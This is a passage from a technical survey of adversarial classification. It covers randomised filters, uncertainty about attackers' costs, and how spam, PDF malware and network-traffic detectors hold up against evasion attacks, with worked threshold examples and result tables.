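In both models, the attacker chooses from a list of vectors. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), the attacker instead chooses a distribution of behaviour, q, from a continuous set, at a modification cost c(q). The defender sees n independent observations of this behaviour before deciding. The attacker's payoff is the probability of escaping detection minus c(q). Honest users always follow the same distribution, p.

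An equilibrium in random strategies still exists, but here the defender hardly needs to randomise. The defender can compare the weighted probabilities of the observations under the attacker's mix of patterns and under honest behaviour, and has to choose at random only if the two are exactly equal. The attacker may still need to randomise.

As n grows, the attacker's choices concentrate on q\*, the pattern with the lowest cost, because a long record exposes even an attacker who has accepted a higher cost to look honest. The defender's errors then fall exponentially, as fast as if every attacker used q\*. This requires honest behaviour to be far enough from every available attack. Suppose honest users produce a certain signal 50% of the time and attackers can choose any rate from 60% to 90%, with 90% having zero cost. A defender who expected 90% would set the threshold at about 73%, and an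 attacker could stay below it by accepting a higher cost. In a simulation of this case, the defender's errors fell at an exponential rate of about 0.032 per observation, instead of the 0.111 given by the formula for q\*.

### An attacker who copies the filter

An attacker who doesn't know the filter can train a copy of it on its past verdicts. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can learn a type of classifier efficiently, an attacker with enough of its verdicts can learn to imitate it just as efficiently. Randomising between two filters limits how accurate the copy can be. If the filters disagree on a share D of emails and the defender uses one of them with probability m, the best copy is wrong on

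D · min(m, 1 − m)

of the emails. This is highest when m is one half.

For targeted attacks, where the attacker looks for a single input that gets through, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should always choose between the two filters with equal probability, however accurate they are. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − D/2, where D is the share of emails on which the filters disagree. If each filter has an error rate of 3%, they can disagree on at most 6% of emails, so the attack works at least 97% of the time. Less accurate filters could disagree more and stop more attacks, but Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend using bad filters on purpose. Their calculation assumes that the filters disagree about disguised emails as often as about ordinary ones, which a defender would have to test.

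Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually use the more accurate filter alone. Randomising fails completely if the attacker can find an input that every filter accepts. In tests on Enron emails, two filters trained on separate sets of features were harder to copy than one, but the advantage faded with more training data because the filters became more alike.

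Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, randomised over the classifier's weights. Their model is a version of Brückner and Scheffer's game in which both players draw their strategies from distributions. On spam and PDF malware, they reported a better balance between detection and false alarms than existing secure classifiers achieved, even against attacks they had not assumed when designing the classifier.

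### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested equal mixes of two decision trees under a squared l2 cost. People knew which trees were in the mix but not which one would judge them. At the most favourable cost level for each data set, the mix was more accurate than the best single tree by 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices. The advantage disappeared when costs were so high that nobody made changes, or so low that everybody could satisfy both trees. Adding more trees helped little.

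Honest people can also change their features in these tests, so the mix deters some of them from adapting when they should. In a one-sided model that loss would not occur, and a mix could never do worse than the average of its two classifiers. But randomising would help the defender only if the mix did better than the better of the two.

Random choices can also help a defender who is still learning. An algorithm in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* occasionally accepts everybody for one round, so nobody has a reason to change and the defender sees true features. This lowers the guaranteed maximum number of mistakes over short periods, but over long ones no randomised method can beat the lower bound known for deterministic methods. These results assume that the defender reveals each random choice before the person responds. Hiding the choice can make the excess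 errors grow in proportion to the number of cases. This result is for the worst case over all possible sequences of people, whereas Geary and Gouk choose their mix for a known population.

### Inconsistent verdicts and repeated attempts

A random classifier can give different verdicts on identical emails from two honest senders. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) avoids this by drawing the random choices in advance and taking a majority vote, which always gives the same input the same label. But the vote is a fixed classifier, so an attacker who learns it can again stop just past the boundary. In the app store example, a majority vote over many draws would almost never flag moderate apps, and the developer could earn at least 3 instead of 1.

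Geary and Gouk reply that when a fixed classifier is strict enough to deter attackers, its designer knows it will also reject some honest people, often those least able to adapt. In the example, the random threshold flags slightly fewer honest apps than the best fixed rule. But under the fixed rule, a developer can find out why the store flagged an app and change it, while under the random one, the flag depends partly on chance. This matters more when someone is refused a loan than when an email is delayed.

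Attackers can also try again. A spam email that gets through half the time has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. In the models of Dritsoula and Roussillon, each attacker gets only one attempt, although the detection cost can include the loss of future attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, an attacker fails (1 − s)/s times on average before succeeding, which is once for s = 0.5 and nine times for s = 0.1. Randomising therefore works best when the attacker loses something with each failure, such as an account or a payment card.

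If resending is free, the defender can tie the random choice to the email's content, so that an identical copy always gets the same verdict and the spammer has to write a new version. Tying the choice to the sender would treat each honest sender consistently, but a spammer would also face a fixed filter and could test it. In Geary and Gouk's fraud experiment, a hidden fixed tree lost its advantage once people had pooled about 100 verdicts, while the random mix kept its advantage even when everyone knew which trees were in it. A defender who ties choices to senders should therefore redraw them regularly.

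Outsiders also need a way to check that the defender chooses at random with the announced probabilities. Geary and Gouk suggest audits or publicly verifiable random numbers. The defender should publish any such numbers only after giving the verdicts, because an attacker who knew them in advance would again face a fixed classifier.

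## Testing the classifier when the cost function is wrong

Every defence described so far relies on an estimate of the attacker's costs. Even the app store that picked its threshold at random had to know what each attack was worth and how much detection would hurt the developer. Such estimates are never exact, so before deploying a classifier the defender should find out how it performs against attackers it did not train for. A reasonable test has four steps:

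1. Keep the classifier and its threshold fixed, and measure false positives on benign inputs that nobody has modified.
2. Compute the attackers' best replies for a range of budgets, from zero to at least twice the budget assumed in training, and record the share of attacks missed at each.
3. Repeat this with attackers who have other costs, such as a different norm, free substitutes or lower prices for some features. Include real edited emails or programs if possible.
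4. At every budget, also try random changes of the same size.

The attackers in the test must respond to the finished classifier. The modified inputs left over from retraining were mostly made to evade earlier versions, so catching them is weak evidence that the finished classifier will catch new attacks. In a one-sided model, the false positive rate is the same in every run because benign inputs don't change. If honest senders may adapt, or somebody may profit from false alarms, the defender should run the sweep on benign inputs too.

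### Sweeping the budget

In the email example, a threshold of 1.0 was best against spammers who could lower a score by up to 1. The next table gives the errors of that threshold for other budgets when only malicious inputs change. The last column is the mean error of the best threshold for each budget.

| True budget | False positives | Missed attacks | Mean error | Lowest possible mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
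| 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 32.9% | 30.9% |

If the true budget is 2, the filter misses half of all attacks instead of 16%. If nobody attacks, the defender's mean error is 9.1%, when 6.7% was possible.

Misjudging the budget mainly changes which kind of error the filter makes. It never raises the mean error more than 2.4 percentage points above the lowest possible value, so the defender has to look at the rates of missed attacks and false positives separately. A defender who knew that the budget was 2 would lower the threshold to 0.5, which would cut missed attacks from 50% to 30.9% but nearly double false positives, also to 30.9%.

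The mistake is more serious when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If blocking a benign email is ten times as bad as missing a malicious one, the best threshold for a budget of 1 is about 2.15. That filter misses 20% of malicious emails when nobody modifies them, 56% when attackers have a budget of 1, and 87% when they have a budget of 2. At a budget of 2, it does slightly more harm than having no filter.

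### Training for one cost and facing another

Li and colleagues tested retrained filters against attackers whose costs differed from those assumed in training. They trained the filters on Enron emails, assuming the exponential cost. In one test, the attacker's cost grew with the square of the distance, and in another, the attacker could swap equivalent words at no cost. They concluded that their method was robust to these mismatches. Li and Vorobeychik also reported in 2018 that retraining was robust to several kinds of wrong assumption about the attacker.

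The first test was fairly easy to pass. With yes-or-no features, the exponential and squared costs both depend only on the number of words changed. Against a linear filter, both attackers change the most heavily weighted words first and differ only in when they stop, so the test resembles varying one attacker's budget.

Free substitution is a bigger departure from the assumed cost function, because it changes which edits attackers prefer. If a spammer replaces "money" with a word the filter ignores, the message has the same features as if the spammer had deleted "money", and retraining has prepared the filter for deletions. A substitute that the filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail would be a harder test. The experiments are good evidence that a retrained filter tolerates mistakes about how much attackers will change their messages, but weaker evidence about attackers who change different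 features.

### When honest people move too

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They study a decision-maker who has to commit to one linear classifier without seeing how people respond. Everybody wants to be accepted, whether they deserve it or not, and the cost of a change grows with

‖Σ^(1/2)(x' − x)‖

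where the matrix Σ sets how expensive each feature is to change.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider any two cost functions with different matrices, however similar, and any number ε between 0 and ½. They prove that there is a population for which each cost function has a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under the first has an error of ε under the second. On the same population, every classifier that is perfect under the second has an error of 1 − ε under the first. (The printed theorem names the second cost function in both places in this last claim, which would be a contradiction.) With ε = ½, a classifier that is perfect under the assumed cost function can be wrong half the time under the true one, even if the two functions differ only slightly.

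They construct that population to make the mistake as harmful as possible, so they also analyse two normal distributions with the same spread. Let m be half the distance between the class means, σ the standard deviation, and ε now the error in how far the defender expects people to move along the line between the means. The mistake then adds

Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − ε)/σ) + Φ((m + ε)/σ)]

to the mean error, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

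In the email example, m is 1.5 and σ is 1. Suppose all senders can lower their scores by 2 but the defender expects 1. By the formula, this mistake raises the error by 9 percentage points, from 6.7% to 15.7%. If only attackers can lower their scores, the same mistake adds only 2 points, from 30.9% to 32.9%. A defender who knows the costs can cancel the shift completely when all senders lower their scores equally, but when only attackers do, most of the added error remains even if the defender knows the costs exactly.

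An error of a given size matters more when the price is low. If a change costs one cent and the defender estimates two, the attacker can make twice as many changes per dollar as the defender expects. A one-cent error in the price of a $20 payment card makes almost no difference.

A cautious defender might assume that every change costs less than it probably does. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that this can also fail, because the classifier then relies on honest people making changes that are too costly for them. Their warning does not apply to a one-sided model, because costs higher than assumed cannot help any attack succeed. The classifier may be stricter than necessary, but its error cannot exceed what the defender expected.

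### Preparing for a set of costs

The remedy that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose is to choose a whole set of plausible cost functions and minimise the largest loss that any of them could cause. In their notation a positive score means acceptance, y is +1 for people who deserve it and −1 for the rest, and the loss for one person is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + u‖w‖\*)}

Here u is the greatest distance anyone is willing to move, and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w under the cost function in question. The product u‖w‖\* is the most anyone can raise their score.

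The cost function affects the loss only through this one number, so the program doesn't have to search through all the matrices in the set. For the current weights, it finds the value of u‖w‖\* that gives the highest total loss by checking only the few values where the loss can peak. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss and repeats.

The loss for deserving people is not convex, which makes this unreliable, so the method adds a penalty of λu‖w‖\*. Setting λ to the share of deserving people is enough to make the problem convex for any cost function. An ordinary l2 penalty might have to be far larger if the cost function assigns a low cost to changing some feature.

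In a one-sided model, the remedy is much simpler. Only the loss on malicious examples depends on the costs, and it is highest when the costs are lowest. The defender can therefore train against the lowest plausible cost of changing each feature, which is the lower bound that Kireev and colleagues recommend. The hinge loss is already convex without the extra penalty. This caution still causes false positives. In the email example, a defender who prepares for a budget of 2 blocks 30.9% of benign mail, even if nobody attacks.

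### Does training on feature changes stop real attacks?

All these results are about attackers who edit features. Tong and colleagues tested whether the same training protects detectors of malicious PDFs against attackers who edit actual files. Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects inside a PDF, keeps the most promising variants, and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still do harm. They measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious PDFs that EvadeML could not get past the detector.

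They retrained each detector on simulated attacks with a squared l2 cost. For comparison, they also retrained each one on files that EvadeML had made from only 40 malicious PDFs.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
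| PDFRate (content, numerical features) | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate (content, yes-or-no features) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Ordinary feature changes were a poor substitute for real attacks on SL2013 and Hidost, the two detectors that examine a file's structure. Holding the conserved features fixed closed most of the gap for SL2013, where they make up only 8 of 6,087 features, and all of it for Hidost, where they make up only 7 of 961.

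Training against a more restricted attacker gives a more robust detector. A likely reason is that the unrestricted attacker deletes the features that make a PDF dangerous. Retraining then adds these harmless-looking copies with a malicious label, so the detector learns to rely less on evidence that no real attacker could remove.

Ordinary feature selection would not have found these features. When Tong and colleagues used a linear classifier to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Guessing which features to fix was also unreliable. Fixing only those related to JavaScript raised SL2013's robustness to 100%, but Hidost's to only 53%.

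The detectors retrained on EvadeML's files performed very well until the researchers tested them against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose what to add to a file, most of them had a robustness of 0%, while the detectors trained on feature changes with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. In another attack, the researchers hid the conserved features by writing telltale names in the files in a different character code. A classifier that used only those features failed every time, but the retrained version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features still resisted 98% of the attacks. Training with the cruder cost function gave broader protection than training on one real attack.

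Retraining gave broader protection, but without the conserved features it also noticeably reduced the share of malicious files that Hidost and the numerical version of PDFRate caught at very low false positive rates. A defender who looked only at the area under the ROC curve, which stayed at about 99%, could easily miss this drop.

### Direction and size

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on text, network traffic and Windows malware. The table gives the share of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

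| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnets, the unrealistic attack ignored rules that real traffic has to satisfy, such as the link between packet and byte counts. None of its examples were valid, yet training on them gave complete protection. For malware, training on unrealistic changes barely helped. Another attack on the malware features satisfied all the validity rules the researchers could write down, and training on it did not help either.

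Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the changes that the realistic and unrealistic attacks made. On a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the similarity between the directions of these changes was about 0.9 or higher for text and botnets. In the botnet data, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved programs thousands of times as far as the unrealistic ones did.

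For malware, the examples differed in more than realism. The detector was a random forest, so the researchers generated one set of unrealistic examples by attacking a separate neural network. Some of those examples may also have been poor attacks on the forest.

The same explanation fits the other experiments. The norm and the feature costs determine the direction of an attack, and the budget determines its size. In the first of Li and colleagues' tests, the cost function was wrong but the attack's direction was almost right, and the filter remained effective. SL2013 and Hidost were hardened against changes in directions that no working PDF could take.

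More computing time does not help if the simulated attacks change inputs in the wrong direction. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated four times as many unrealistic examples for text and malware and saw no improvement. Before training, a defender with a few dozen real attacks can compare the direction and size of their changes with those of the simulated attacks. If the directions differ, the defender should first correct the cost function or hold some features constant. If only the sizes differ, changing the budget may be enough.

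### What people do with a filter

The attackers in these experiments are computer programs. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) instead recruited 265 people online and paid them to get spam and phishing emails past a filter. Li and colleagues based the model of human attackers they used for retraining on this study. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier with 500 word features, although Li and colleagues describe it as an SVM.

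Each participant had 20 attempts to rewrite an email. A blocked version scored zero, and an accepted one scored more the closer it was to the original. The researchers measured closeness by either the l1 cost or the equivalence-class cost, without telling participants which. For some tasks, the researchers also reversed the filter's output at random 10% of the time. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 10 to 100 for each email.

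| Filter | l1 cost | Equivalence-class cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without random verdicts | 24.0 | 30.1 |
| With random verdicts | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Scores were 25% higher under the equivalence-class cost when the filter was predictable, and about the same when it was not. Part of the difference is automatic, because the equivalence-class cost can be lower for the same edit. Less than 3% of the edits people made were synonyms, while more than 45% were changes of one or two letters, many of them deliberate misspellings. A defender who had built equivalence classes from a thesaurus would have missed most of the edits.

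The predictable filter blocked 77% of the participants' attempts, and the noisy one blocked 82%. If people had submitted the same emails to both, the random reversals would have lowered the noisy filter's block rate to about 72%, because most emails were blocked to begin with, so the noise must have made it harder to learn how the filter worked. People also spent less time on the next attempt after several failures in a row.

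Emails were harder to disguise when more of their words were features of the filter, which supports keeping substitutes in the feature set. However, there were only ten emails, and they also differed in other ways.

These people were not professional spammers, and they worked by hand. Software can keep generating variants long after a person would give up, so the defender should test the filter against both the human results and calculated best replies, as separate scenarios. A filter that is adequate against people but fails against calculated attacks is safe only as long as attackers don't automate their work.

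### What a uniform budget can establish

When the attacker's cost function is unknown, researchers often give every feature the same l∞ budget. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa et al., 2026) does this for two data sets of network traffic. Tabular foundation models learn from many artificial tables in advance, then classify new rows using labelled examples supplied at the time of use. The study tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, along with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

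Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every feature by up to a set budget, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations, and compared calculated changes with random ones at each budget. On the CIC-IDS2017 data set, the calculated attack on TabICL succeeded 35 percentage points more often than random noise at the smallest budget, but only 0.6 points more often at the largest. Almost any disturbance of that size fooled the model, so the high success rate was weak evidence of the attacker's skill. On the other data set, the gap for the same model grew from 0.1 points at the smallest budget to 51 at the largest.

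The comparison slightly favours the calculated attack. The random changes were drawn uniformly between the lower and upper limits, so on average they used half of the budget in each feature, while the attack could use all of it. A stricter control would raise or lower every feature by the full budget, choosing the direction at random.

A test with the wrong cost function can show that small changes in feature values can change a model's classification, and whether the attacker has to choose those changes carefully, but not what an attack would cost or whether anyone could carry it out. Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every feature independently, and say their results do not show that the altered rows correspond to possible network traffic. A change of half a standard deviation may be trivial for one feature and impossible for another. They also count every correctly classified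 row whose predicted label changes, so their count combines missed attacks with false alarms.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) come closer to a realistic test in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. Their attack produces only records that satisfy known validity rules, and they measure accuracy only on the class of interest. On loan data, the attack reduced the accuracy of an earlier version of TabPFN to 8.5% and that of TabICL to 10.2%, while the most robust specialised model still had 52.6% accuracy.

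They also underestimated the attacker's budget on purpose, training defences for a distance of 0.3 and attacking them with 0.5. Giving a foundation model altered examples to learn from raised its accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, while a specialised model trained against attacks reached 81.5%. Because the attack always used the same budget, we cannot separate the weakness of the defence from the effect of underestimating the attacker. Testing attack budgets from 0 to 0.5 would make this possible.

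### Putting probabilities on the costs

After the sweep, the defender still has to choose a classifier. One option is to pick the classifier that performs best under the worst plausible cost function, but this gives unlikely attackers as much weight as likely ones. The other is to assign each cost function a probability and minimise the average error, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the defender in the email example considers budgets of 0, 1 and 2 equally likely.

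| Aim | Threshold | False positives | Missed at budget 0 / 1 / 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 1.03 | 15.2% | 2.4% / 16.6% / 51.2% | 19.3% |
| Lowest worst-case error | 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% / 6.7% / 30.9% | 21.8% |

The first threshold is almost the same as the one for a known budget of 1, so this kind of uncertainty alone does not justify a stricter filter. A defender who cannot tolerate missing half of all attacks should give missed attacks more weight instead of exaggerating the probability of a large budget.

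Adversarial risk analysis, an approach from decision theory, applies this idea to the attacker's whole problem. The defender draws many possible cost functions at random, computes the attacker's best reply under each, and counts how often an original input x becomes x'. The probability of seeing x' from an attacker is then

P(x' | malicious) = Σ P(x | malicious) · P(attacker turns x into x'), summed over all x

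In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the last factor was always 0 or 1 because the defender knew the costs. The defender can also draw the attacker's gains and the attacker's beliefs about the filter at random. The main drawback is computing time, since a thousand draws require computing a thousand best replies for every malicious input.

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans et al., 2013) models a game in which the attacker knows their own objective, while the learner has only a probability distribution over it. The paper gives conditions under which this game has exactly one equilibrium. The model assumes that the attacker also knows the learner's distribution. Adversarial risk analysis does not make this assumption.

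The defender can update the probabilities of the attacker's possible budgets once the filter is in use. With a threshold of 1.0, the filter should miss about 16% of malicious emails if the budget is 1 and 50% if it is 2. Missing nine out of 20 malicious emails is therefore about 100 times as likely under a budget of 2 as under a budget of 1. This calculation works only if the sample includes missed emails in their true proportion. User complaints will not provide such a sample, because many people delete spam without reporting it, so the defender also has to check a random sample of accepted mail.
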